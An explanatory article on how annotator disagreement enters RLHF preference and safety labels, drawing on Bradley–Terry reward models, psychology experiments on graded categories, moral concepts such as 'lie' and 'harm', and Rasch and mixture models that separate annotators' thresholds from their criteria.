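# Graded concepts and annotator disagreement in preference and safety labels

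## How human labels train AI models, and what the labels assume

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It can then write fluently on almost any subject, but it also tends to reproduce harmful or biased material from that text. Developers therefore train it further, partly on human judgments, in a stage called post-training. They pay people, called annotators or raters, to read the model's answers and record which of two is better, or whether one is harmful. These recorded judgments are called labels. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the labels to train a scoring model, then use its scores to train the language model.

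Annotators often give different answers to the same question. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, and some may come from the wording of the question, since "helpful" and "harmful" look like graded concepts, which apply more clearly to some things than to others and have no sharp boundary. Annotators may also want different things from an AI system. Researchers disagree about how much each of these causes contributes, and about whether a training method should keep the disagreement or average it away.

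### Absolute labels and comparisons

For an absolute label, an annotator judges one text on its own, such as whether an answer is harmful or how good it is from 1 to 5. For a comparison, the annotator judges which of two texts is better. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings of single answers as supplementary data.

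A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. As Lambert points out, an annotator can choose the least wrong answer even when every answer is wrong. An absolute label doesn't rank answers that receive the same label, so two answers labeled harmless may differ a great deal in quality. To call a text harmful, an annotator needs a threshold, an amount of harm above which the word applies. Judging which of two texts is more harmful requires no threshold, though the annotator still has to settle on criteria, the qualities to look at.

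Annotators can also record how strongly they prefer one answer, commonly on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on RLHF in 2022 used an eight-point scale with no tie option, so annotators who found the answers equally good still had to favor one. Lambert notes that the developers then reduced these ratings to a binary signal for training, which removed the distinction between strong and slight preferences.

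### One pair of answers and five annotators

Suppose a user has locked the keys inside a car and asks how to get in. Answer A recommends calling a locksmith or a roadside service. Answer B explains how to open the door with a wedge and a long rod. Five annotators compare the answers. Three prefer A, two because B would also help a thief and one because B's method could damage the door. The other two prefer B because it answers the question.

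Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the usual pipeline into four steps. First, annotators rank answers. Second, if several people ranked the same answers, someone combines their rankings. Third, the combined rankings are used to train a reward model, which learns to score an AI system's answers from these human judgments. Fourth, the reward model's scores are used to tune the language model.

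The simplest way to combine the five is majority vote. A wins three to two, and the stored record is "A chosen, B rejected". A pair that split five to zero leaves exactly the same record. This is a hard label: a single answer stored for an item. The records that customers supply under Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* have this shape, with a prompt, one preferred response and one dispreferred response. The alternative is a soft label, the share of annotators who gave each answer, which here is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. (Machine-learning researchers also use "soft label" for the spread of probabilities that one model passes to another in training. Here it always means shares of annotators.)

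The same choice exists for absolute labels. If the annotators were asked whether B is harmful, the two worried about thieves might say yes and the other three no. Majority vote would then label B harmless, while a soft label would record 0.4 for harmful.

Next comes the reward model, which gives each answer a number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred:

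P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 0.4. Then exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, and 1/(1 + 0.67) is about 0.60, which happens to match the split among the five annotators. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to both scores changes nothing, and a reward model trained this way has no built-in zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

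Training adjusts the scores so as to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the predicted probability fits the stored label. With a hard label for A the loss is −ln P. With the soft label it is −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P). The two pull in different directions once the gap between the scores passes 0.4:

| Score gap (rA − rB) | P(A preferred) | Loss, hard label | Loss, soft label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
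| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

With the hard label, widening the gap always lowers the loss for this pair. Other pairs in the training data and the limited length of training keep the gap finite, but nothing in this pair's record keeps it at 0.4. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 60 percent for A. Developers can get the same effect by storing all five answers as separate records, three for A and two for B, because the five losses add up to five times the soft-label loss.

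The split can also vanish without a majority vote. If only one annotator sees each pair, which is cheaper, nobody observes the split, and an annotator picked at random from these five would choose A three times in five. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' responses are preferences at all, write that developers not only train reward models to predict the majority label but also filter out items with high disagreement or give them less weight. Filtering might remove our locked-car pair from the data altogether.

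Even if a reward model learns exactly that 60 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the tuned model may not give A 60 percent of the time. Tuning makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model is equally likely to give A or B and has no other options, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((rA − rB)/β), where rA and rB are the rewards for the two answers. With a reward gap of 0.4 and β = 1, the tuned model gives A about 60 percent of the time. With the same gap and β = 0.1, the odds become exp(4), or about 55 to 1, and the model gives A about 98 percent of the time. Sometimes developers want this, because a user needs one answer, but nobody can then tell from the tuned model's behaviour whether the annotators were divided.

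A soft label doesn't show whether annotators were unsure or firmly divided. A share of 0.6 for A could come from five people who each lean slightly towards A and might have answered differently on another day, or from three people firmly for A and two firmly for B. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), who survey RLHF as a statistical problem, describe the feedback as noisy, subjective and often heterogeneous. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for noise, but it gives each answer only one score, regardless of who is judging.

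### Where human labels enter training today

Developers now train models with other signals as well as human labels. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two of them alongside RLHF. For mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer against a known solution and reward it automatically. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. A language model applies the criteria one by one, and the results are combined into a single reward. In constitutional AI, a related method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write general principles and a language model judges answers by them, so no annotator ranks the answers.

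Cost is a large part of the reason developers use AI labels in place of human ones. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between one and ten dollars or more, and one from an AI model less than a cent. Some recipes now collect no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, took prompts from an older human-preference dataset, ignored its preference labels during reinforcement learning, and used an existing open reward model for every reward.

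The large developers still use human labels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the post-training material and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (July 2026) repeats the entry on preference data for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, but also reports that crowd workers help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

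None of these documents gives the proportions or explains how the company combines labels from annotators who disagree. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown and that frontier laboratories guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Some of the research Lambert reviews favours sending the hard items to people and the rest to AI models. The hard items seem likely to be the ones annotators disagree about most, so this approach would concentrate human labels on contested items.

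Newer methods can also rely on human comparisons. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric and another uses it to judge answers. The rubric makes the criteria explicit, but both models still learn from hard labels, with a 0 or a 1 marking the preferred response in each pair.

### What a yes/no label shares with the classical view of concepts

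On the classical view, a concept is defined by conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership. For example, a number is even if and only if it is whole and divisible by two. It follows that every item either belongs to the concept or doesn't, and that no member belongs more than any other, so 4 is no more even than 1,006. It also follows that if two people disagree about an item, at least one of them is mistaken about the item or the definition.

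When a yes/no harm label is stored as the majority's answer, each text counts as either harmful or not, all the texts marked harmful count equally, and the minority's answers look like errors. Laboratory experiments on everyday categories give reason to doubt that most concepts work this way.

A developer can use yes/no labels without believing in the classical view. A fairground ride's minimum height doesn't imply that tallness has a sharp boundary. An AI system must either answer a request or decline it, so somebody has to draw a line there too. But the ride has one minimum height for everyone, while annotators given only the word "harmful" each have to choose their own threshold. Two annotators can see the same amount of danger in instructions for opening a car door and still give opposite labels, because one requires more danger before calling something harmful. Neither has misread the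 text, but a majority vote cannot distinguish this case from one in which somebody has.

### Three assumptions

Ghafouri and colleagues set out what the standard pipeline takes for granted. They write about preferences, but their points carry over to safety labels:

1. The annotator has a judgment about the item.
2. The task captures that judgment.
3. When annotators disagree, combining their answers recovers one true answer.

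These assumptions can hold to different degrees. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that they are reasonable when annotators understand the question the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. This is the case, for example, when one answer is plainly better than the other. Most disagreement is then random error, and averaging removes it. The assumptions hold less well for value-laden or ambiguous items.

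Annotators may give a label without having a judgment about the question. Someone who would choose A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on that. An annotator who has to rate a routine greeting may have no preference at all, but will still enter a number because an answer is required. The two cases look alike in a dataset with one answer per person, but asking the same person again helps to separate them.

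Asking annotators the same question again does not help when the task itself is unclear. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practically usable to a third. Each can be consistent from week to week while answering a different question from the others. Coyne contrasts asking which output best fits company policy, asking whether most people would find it offensive, and asking whether the system should be unable to produce it. One annotator could reasonably give three different answers. Coyne conjectures that instructions that are vague about which question to answer may partly explain the low agreement that RLHF studies often report.

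The assumption about combining answers depends on the annotators' role. They may stand in for the developer, as they did in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned by RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off in choosing annotators. When annotators stand in for the developer, a dissenting label is an error by definition. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter the workers by agreement. Coyne reads this as treating annotators as independent sources of evidence.

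If the labels are evidence about a fact, there is a good argument for majority vote, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If five annotators each have a 70 percent chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that there is a fact to be right about and that the annotators' errors are independent. A shared misreading of the instructions would violate the second assumption. If the developer wants to know a community's standard, Coyne argues, the developer should estimate the share of annotators who choose each label, and a three-to-two split is a finding about that community.

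Coyne also describes a third role, in which annotators are a representative sample of the public with some authority to decide how the system behaves. Majority rule then settles disputes, and it can be fair without revealing any truth about the item. The argument for it is moral rather than statistical, because it rests on the idea that people who lose one vote should have other chances to be in the majority.

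## Laboratory experiments on how people categorize

In the 1970s psychologists began to test the classical view of concepts with everyday words such as "furniture", "fruit" and "bird". They asked people about typicality, which is how good an example of a category something is, and about membership, which is whether it belongs to the category at all. A yes/no safety label records only a judgment about membership.

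### Typicality and family resemblance

Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked students to rate on a seven-point scale how well each item fitted their idea or image of a category. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, explained the task to their own students by saying that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which you would rather own. On average, Rosch's students rated chair and sofa highest as furniture, and vase and telephone lowest. For weapons, they rated gun highest, and words, foot and screwdriver lowest.

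A definition of furniture doesn't explain why people rate a sofa as more typical than a vase. Rosch and Mervis looked for an explanation in the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, that members of a category have overlapping features, as relatives' faces do, but no one feature that they all share. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of items from six categories, with 20 items per category. Each student was given a few items and had 90 seconds for each. An attribute's score was the number of items in the category that had it, so an attribute of 14 of the 20 vehicles scored 14. An item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. This sum correlated strongly with rated typicality, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

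In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis thought people might feel sure that a category has a definition, even when they can't produce one, because they think of its best examples, which do have a lot in common. Someone who writes a rule about harmful text while picturing the clearest cases could make the same mistake.

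Since these results are correlations, Rosch and Mervis also invented categories made of letter strings, where they could control the overlap. People learned the strings with more overlap more easily, recognized them faster and rated them as more typical.

Average typicality ratings hide a good deal of variation. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) reviews figures from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. Across 20 groups, the average correlation between two people's ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.60. People's ratings correlated at about 0.80 with those they had given more than an hour earlier. Scott defends the stability of concepts and points out that people mostly changed their ratings of items in the middle of the scale, where they had the most room to move. Group averages look much steadier because individual differences cancel out, so a stable average is no evidence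 that any two raters agree. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the averages of two groups of k people should correlate at kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.45 and k = 40, that comes to 0.97.

### Asking the same students twice

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, studied how people judge category membership. Thirty Princeton students were given 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, and answered yes or no to whether the item belonged to the category. They repeated the task in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were, so nobody's typicality ratings could influence their own membership decisions.

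The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about highly typical members of a category, such as a chair for furniture, and about unrelated items, such as a cucumber. They disagreed with each other about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about these items from one session to the next.

Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, report that 17 percent of answers went against the majority and 12 percent changed between sessions. Both averages include the many clear cases. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* reports changes of up to 22 percent on borderline items, which is compatible with 12 percent overall. Sources disagree about the interval between sessions: the textbook chapter gives two weeks, Verheyen and colleagues give one month, and Hampton, Dubois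 and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, give four weeks. The longer interval is probably right, because both research teams based their own repeat tests on this experiment. A longer interval also makes it less likely that students simply remembered their earlier answers.

Disagreement between students would not by itself refute the classical view, because each student might have had a different exact definition of furniture. The reversals are harder to explain this way, since a student would have had to switch definitions within a few weeks.

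Some of the students' disagreement about borderline cases came from individuals wavering, but more of it came from lasting differences between them. When Hampton and colleagues ran their own test and retest with 60 students, about 35 percent of answers to items in the middle of the typicality scale went against the majority, and about 18 percent changed on the retest. If every student had the same 35 percent chance of giving the minority answer each time, about 46 percent of answers would have changed (2 × 0.35 × 0.65). The actual rate was less than half of that, so most students who gave the minority answer must have given it again.

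Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 Belgian students to judge whether items, mostly borderline cases, belonged to given categories, then repeated the test about a month later. For ordinary categories such as fish, sports and tools, 16 percent of answers changed. Only eight of the 132 items on the full list got the same answer from every student both times, and all eight were clear members such as goldfish and hammer.

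### A summary or a set of remembered cases

Psychologists have two main theories of how similarity produces these gradual boundaries. In one, prototype theory, a person compares the new item with a summary of the category. Smith and Medin (1981) say people often abstract this summary from many instances, and it need not match any real one. A summary of birds might include feathers, flight, song and nests in trees, with some attributes weighted more than others. *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) defends a version in which a person judges how well the item matches the weighted attributes and says it belongs if the match passes a threshold. The attributes can include purpose or parentage, so similarity here means more than looking alike.

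On exemplar theory people compare the new item with particular cases they remember. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that a new item acts as a cue, which brings to mind information about similar items stored in memory. Robert Nosofsky developed their model in the 1980s into what is now the standard formula. In a simple form, with two categories, it is:

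P(harmful) = S(harmful) / (S(harmful) + S(harmless))

S(harmful) is the sum of exp(−d) over every harmful case the person remembers, where d is the case's distance from the new item. S(harmless) is the same sum over the remembered harmless cases. A case at distance 0 adds 1 to the sum, and more distant cases add less.

An annotator judging answer B from the locked-car example, the one with the wedge and the rod, might remember three texts. Two were harmful: a car thief's guide at distance 1 from the answer and a burglar's guide to house locks at distance 2. The third, a locksmith's leaflet at distance 1.5, was harmless. Their similarities to the answer are exp(−1) = 0.368, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−1.5) = 0.223, so the probability of "harmful" is (0.368 + 0.135)/(0.368 + 0.135 + 0.223) = 0.69.

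A second annotator remembers the same three texts, and also remembers being rescued by a roadside mechanic who used this method. This harmless case is very close to the new item, at distance 0.5, so it adds exp(−0.5) = 0.607 to the harmless side. The probability of "harmful" drops to 0.503/1.333, or 0.38. Both annotators know what "harmful" means and have read the text correctly, but the first will usually say yes and the second will usually say no. If the second annotator doesn't recall the mechanic one day, their probability goes back up to 0.69, so differences in recall can also lead one person to reverse an earlier answer.

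People with identical memories can also judge the same answer differently. In Nosofsky's full model, distance is a weighted sum of differences along several dimensions, and the weights represent how much attention a person pays to each. Suppose the thief's guide differs from the new answer by 0.2 in method and 1.8 in purpose. Equal weights of 0.5 give the distance of 1 used above. For an annotator who puts 0.9 of the weight on method, the distance is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36 and the similarity is 0.70. For an annotator who puts 0.9 on purpose, the distance is 1.64 and the similarity is 0.19. Because their criteria differ, the first annotator treats the thief's guide as highly relevant and the second nearly ignores it.

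Membership data like McCloskey and Glucksberg's don't settle whether people categorize by remembered cases or by a summary of the category, because both theories predict clear cases at the extremes and unclear ones in between. The difference may still matter for how developers train annotators. If annotators judge by remembered cases, giving them all the same worked examples should bring their answers closer together, whereas a list of criteria would be the more natural remedy if they judge by a summary.

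### Whether typicality measures membership

Graded typicality ratings don't prove that membership in a concept comes in degrees. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman argued this in 1983 in *What some concepts might not be*, using concepts with exact definitions. People rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they also held that a number is either odd or it isn't.

The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that typicality and category membership reflect different psychological processes. They compared robins with penguins. Almost everyone agrees that both are birds, so both have a degree of membership of 1, but robins are much more typical. If they are right, similarity to a prototype could explain typicality without explaining membership.

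Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replies that two measures can behave differently and still depend on the same quantity. A teacher can use one exam mark both to grade students and to decide who passes, and two students who pass may have very different marks. Let x be an item's similarity to the prototype, measured from the threshold. Typicality can keep rising with x, while degree of membership follows a curve that flattens out at 1, such as:

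M = exp(x)/(1 + exp(x))

This is the same curve that the Bradley–Terry model applies to the difference between two scores. If a penguin has x = 4 and a robin has x = 8, their typicality differs by four units, but their degrees of membership are 0.98 and 0.9997, which nobody could tell apart in an experiment. An item at x = 0 has a membership of 0.5, and people would disagree about whether it belongs to the category.

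The reply works for robins and penguins but not for odd numbers, because similarity to other odd numbers doesn't make a number slightly odd. Hampton accepts that prototype theory doesn't cover concepts with explicit definitions, such as "prime number" or "grandmother". Evidence that an ordinary concept is graded therefore has to come from membership decisions. People who know the rule for odd numbers should not disagree about whether 447 is odd or change their answers a month later, whereas McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did both when asked whether bookends are furniture.

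If a single similarity lies behind both measures, typicality ratings should also predict membership decisions. There should be no pair of items where people find the first more typical but accept the second more often. Hampton tested this on 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items, in 17 categories, after removing overlapping items and one category that had too few left. Because the lists contained different proportions of real members, Hampton first adjusted the typicality scale for each category. The best-fitting line was:

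z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

The cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve, converts z into the predicted share of people who say yes. That share is about 12 percent for an item with an adjusted typicality of 3, 50 percent at 5.1, and 86 percent at 7. The equation accounted for about 86 percent of the variance in the actual shares, a figure raised by items that were easy to reject, such as "car" as an animal. For the 324 items that between 5 and 95 percent of students had accepted, the correlation between predicted and actual shares was 0.85, which corresponds to about 72 percent of the variance.

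Hampton then looked at the 36 items whose typicality ratings were worst at predicting how often students accepted them as category members. Students classed whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. They also accepted fever as a disease and orange juice as a fruit less often than predicted. Both are closely associated with the category but are not quite the right kind of thing to be members. Unfamiliar creatures such as the lamprey had lower typicality ratings than would be expected from the share of students who accepted them.

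To test these explanations, Hampton had 20 more students say which items were unfamiliar, which were parts or properties of a member, and which belonged or failed to belong only "technically speaking". These judgments all helped predict the deviations. For the borderline cases of tadpole, shark, lamprey, stingray and seahorse, some students chose "only technically" a fish and others chose "technically not" a fish. These students seem to have believed that a technical answer existed without agreeing on what it was. Annotators who defer to a law or policy they only partly know could disagree in the same way.

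Other experiments are harder for the similarity account to explain. The psychologist Lance Rips asked people about a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. Across several such questions, 63 percent put the object in the category whose size varies, like pizza, but 69 percent found it more similar to the category whose size is fixed, like the quarter. Hampton attributes this to different thresholds for membership. An object has to match a quarter very closely to count as one, but pizzas can vary a lot. In another of Rips's stories, hazardous chemicals turned a bird-like creature into something like an insect. People found it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton concedes that different thresholds can't explain this result, but criticizes how Rips ran the experiment. Similarity seems to account for most everyday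 decisions about category membership, but people also use what they believe about an item's origin or underlying nature.

A curve fitted to group data also can't show whether each person's boundary is blurred. Thirty people with sharp boundaries in slightly different places would produce the same smooth curve as thirty people with the same blurred boundary. Hampton uses the reversals between sessions to argue that individuals' boundaries are blurred as well. To measure this blur separately from differences between people, researchers need models that estimate each person's threshold.

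### Telling people what the classification is for

The students in these experiments may have disagreed because nobody told them why they were classifying things. A television might count as furniture to someone designing a living room but not to someone planning the electrical outlets. The psychologists Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks have defended the view that people may each have a fairly exact concept for every purpose, but pick different purposes when the experimenter doesn't supply one. If so, much apparent disagreement about harmful text might disappear once a developer explained what the labels were for.

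Hampton and colleagues tested the idea with eight categories of 24 items each. One group of 20 students categorized the items without a stated purpose. A second group had a technical purpose, such as applying tax rules to furniture and tools or monitoring fish for a government agency. The third had a practical purpose, such as a department store's stock database or a library index, and aimed to put things where people would expect to find them. All three groups repeated the task three to four weeks later.

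Stating a purpose made almost no difference. Answers went against the majority 18.6 percent of the time with no stated purpose, 18.0 percent with a technical one and 17.1 percent with a practical one. These differences were not statistically significant. In every group, about 90 percent of answers stayed the same on the retest. The experiment was small, but it had a better than 97 percent chance of detecting a drop in disagreement of five percentage points.

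The students might have skimmed the stories, so in a second experiment 40 new students explained the situation aloud and spent a minute considering how they would classify things before they began. Recordings showed that they had understood the situation, though many said they would go by gut feeling. Disagreement stayed at 17 percent for the practical purpose and was higher, at 21 percent, for the technical one. It may have been higher because thinking about regulations led students to invent different rules, but the experiment could not confirm this. In a third experiment, another 40 students could choose between clear-cut answers and degrees of membership, and those with a technical purpose were no more inclined to treat membership as all or nothing.

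The one exception came in the first experiment, when students classified tools for the department store. Disagreement fell from 21 to 17 percent, and consistency rose from 87 to 90 percent. The store setting also made students less willing to count electrical appliances, which stores sell in another department, as furniture. Hampton and colleagues suggest that the familiar setting helped, rather than a purpose as such. Students already knew how a department store is laid out and could answer from that shared knowledge.

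An instruction to label text "so that the assistant is safe" resembles the purposes that made no difference in these experiments. The experiments did not test detailed annotation guidelines, since their stories contained neither definitions nor worked examples of borderline cases. The department-store result gives some hope that guidelines would help if they tied the label to a setting all the annotators know.

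### "Lie" and "harm"

Experiments on categories such as furniture and fruit show that competent speakers can disagree with each other, and change their own answers, when no values are at stake. Inconsistent labels therefore don't by themselves show that annotators are careless or that their values conflict. But the experiments don't measure how much of the disagreement about harmful text arises in the same way, because annotators who judge harm can also differ in what they value and in what they expect a reader to do with the text. Neither difference arises when people judge whether bookends are furniture.

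Hampton distinguishes categories whose best examples are near the average from those whose best examples are towards an extreme. A person becomes a more typical bully by becoming more aggressive, with no obvious upper limit. Words like this depend heavily on a standard of comparison, so a violent hamster may be much less violent than a friendly pit bull. "Harmful", unlike "furniture", seems to be this kind of word. If so, how far a text is past a threshold may matter more than how closely it resembles an average harmful text, and annotators who compare it with different things will set different thresholds.

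In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published *Prototype Semantics*, a study of the word "lie". They proposed that a full-blown lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories covering every combination of these elements and asked people whether the speaker in each had lied and how sure they were. In one story, a girl who wants to avoid a test tells her mother that she is sick. She believes this is false and means to deceive, but she turns out to be sick, so her statement is true.

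Respondents gave the highest scores to the story with all three elements and the lowest to the story with none, with the rest in between. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity. A moral word can therefore have better and worse examples, and people can weigh its elements in a fairly orderly way. However, the scores combined people's answers with their confidence, so an average near the middle of the scale, like a soft label, doesn't show whether people were unsure or confident but divided.

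The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray set out the leading account of this type for "harm" in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018). They hold that people judge an act by how closely it fits a template in which an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable victim. On this account, harm is a matter of degree and depends on the perceiver, and acts seem more immoral the more harm people see in them. Two people who agree on the template can still disagree about an act if only one of them sees a victim, for instance when the act affects an animal or a fetus. In earlier experiments with Adrian Ward, Schein and Gray found that people saw victims even in supposedly harmless offences, and did so more when they had to answer quickly.

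Critics doubt that harm explains so much. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that many people condemn acts such as a family eating its pet dog after a car has killed it, even though the story is written so that nobody gets hurt. Haidt and Jesse Graham treat purity, loyalty and respect for authority as moral concerns in their own right, and they think people may mention harm afterwards to justify a reaction that had another cause. Schein and Gray answer that perceived harm is what counts, even if the experimenter stipulated that there was none. But the theory becomes hard to test if any condemned act can turn out to involve perceived harm. In 2022, Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow challenged the theory with the opposite kind of case, in which one person deliberately harms another and most people don't think it wrong.

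This dispute affects what a "harmful" label means. If Schein and Gray are right, annotators who disagree mostly see different victims or different amounts of damage, and asking them who would be hurt and how badly should reveal the difference. If the critics are right, some annotators mark a text harmful because it seems degrading or disloyal, and others leave a damaging text unmarked because they think the damage is justified. A yes/no answer would then mix judgments about damage with judgments about wrongness, even among annotators with the same threshold for damage.

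## Statistical models that separate thresholds from criteria

Two people can disagree about whether a word applies because they have different thresholds or different criteria. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, illustrate both with sports. Suppose Ann and Ben think that a sport has to be physically demanding. Hiking is more demanding than darts, so Ann might accept both as sports while Ben, who has a higher threshold, accepts only hiking. Carla thinks that a sport needs rules and competition, so she accepts darts and rejects hiking. Ann and Ben could settle their disagreement by agreeing how demanding a sport must be. Ann and Carla would first have to agree on criteria, and might then still disagree about the threshold.

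If people applied their thresholds exactly, anyone who shared Ann and Ben's criteria and accepted darts would also accept hiking, so accepting only darts would be a sure sign of different criteria. But people waver, and someone like Ben will sometimes accept darts and reject hiking by chance. Researchers need a model of how often this happens by chance to distinguish it from a real difference in criteria.

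### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the model in 1960 for aptitude tests, where a person's ability and a question's difficulty together determine the probability of a correct answer. For category judgments, the same formula relates an item's position b, which is how well the item meets the shared criteria, to a person's threshold t:

P(yes) = exp(b − t)/(1 + exp(b − t))

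An item exactly at a person's threshold has a 50 percent chance of a yes. Take three texts at positions −1, 0 and 1 on a scale of harm, and two annotators who decide whether each text is harmful:

| Text's position | P(yes), annotator with threshold −1 | P(yes), annotator with threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Both annotators become more likely to say yes as the harm increases, so they rank the texts in the same order. Yet they would give opposite answers about the middle text 61 percent of the time (0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27), and each would change their own answer about it on 39 percent of retests (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Even though they share criteria, about 5 percent of the time one would say yes to the text at −1 and no to the text at 1, while the other would do the reverse.

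In *A probabilistic threshold model*, Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010) fitted this model to answers from 250 first-year psychology students in Leuven. The students said yes or no to 24 items for each of eight categories, using Dutch translations of the lists from Hampton's experiments on stated purposes. For each category, the researchers estimated 24 item positions, 250 personal thresholds and one slope, which sets how quickly the probability of a yes rises as an item passes the threshold.

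They then simulated 100 sets of answers from the fitted model and found that the real answers resembled them. Depending on the category, the model fitted 46 to 76 percent of the simulated sets worse than it fitted the real one. Another 40 students rated how typical the items were, and their average ratings correlated with the estimated positions at 0.94 to 0.98. This is good support for Hampton's view that people judge membership by placing a threshold on a scale of similarity.

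The model also predicted where the students would disagree. For items in the middle of the typicality scale, 37 percent of the students' answers went against the majority, and the model predicted 36 percent. At both ends of the scale, the actual and predicted figures were 2 percent. When the researchers gave everyone the same threshold in the model, it predicted that people would contradict themselves as often as they contradicted each other, contrary to what McCloskey and Glucksberg had found.

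The Rasch model predicts how often people contradict themselves less well than the paper suggests. These students answered only once, so Verheyen and colleagues estimated their inconsistency from the fitted probabilities. For items of middling typicality, a student had on average a 26 percent chance of giving the less likely of their two answers. The paper compares this with the roughly 18 percent of answers that changed when Hampton and colleagues retested people on the same items, but the two figures measure different things. Someone with a 26 percent chance of giving the less likely answer each time would change their answer on 38 percent of retests (2 × 0.26 × 0.74). Averaging over students with different chances lowers this figure, though never below 26 percent. People therefore seem to be more consistent than the model implies. They may hold stable views about particular items that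 appear as chance in the model because it uses the same ordering of items for everyone.

Students' thresholds in different categories were weakly correlated. Of the 28 correlations, 22 were statistically significant, and the highest, between furniture and tools, was 0.34. If annotators are similar to these students, a developer who knows that an annotator is strict about insults can't assume that the same person is strict about medical risk.

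### Finding groups with different criteria

Verheyen and Storms reanalyzed the same 250 students' answers without assuming that everyone orders the items alike. Their mixture model divides the students into groups whose members share one set of item positions but each have their own threshold. It uses the Rasch formula, except that b is the item's position for that person's group and each group has its own slope.

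The researchers inferred each student's group from the student's answers, which are more probable under one group's ordering than under another's. In the final solution for sports, the group that favors darts had hiking at −1.25 and darts at 0.38, and the group that favors hiking had hiking at 0.45 and darts at −0.95. Suppose a student accepts hiking and rejects darts, and assume for simplicity a threshold of 0 and a slope of 1. The probability of these two answers is 0.22 × 0.41, or 0.09, in the group that favors darts, and 0.61 × 0.72, or 0.44, in the group that favors hiking, which is nearly five times as high. The student's other 22 answers then raise or lower this ratio. A computer assigns students to groups in this way, re-estimates each group's item positions from its members' answers, and repeats both steps thousands of times. Each student's final group is the one they were assigned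 to most often.

Adding groups generally improves the fit, so the researchers tried one to five groups and used the Bayesian Information Criterion to choose the number. This criterion weighs closeness of fit against the number of estimates in the model. Each extra group requires 24 new item positions, so it is worth adding only if it accounts for the answers of many students.

| Category | Groups | Share of students in each group | Correlation between groups' item positions |
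|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, vegetables, furniture | 1 | 100% | – |
| Sports | 2 | 51%, 49% | 0.91 |
| Tools | 2 | 54%, 46% | 0.89 |
| Insects | 2 | 72%, 28% | 0.79 |
| Fish | 2 | 79%, 21% | 0.73 |
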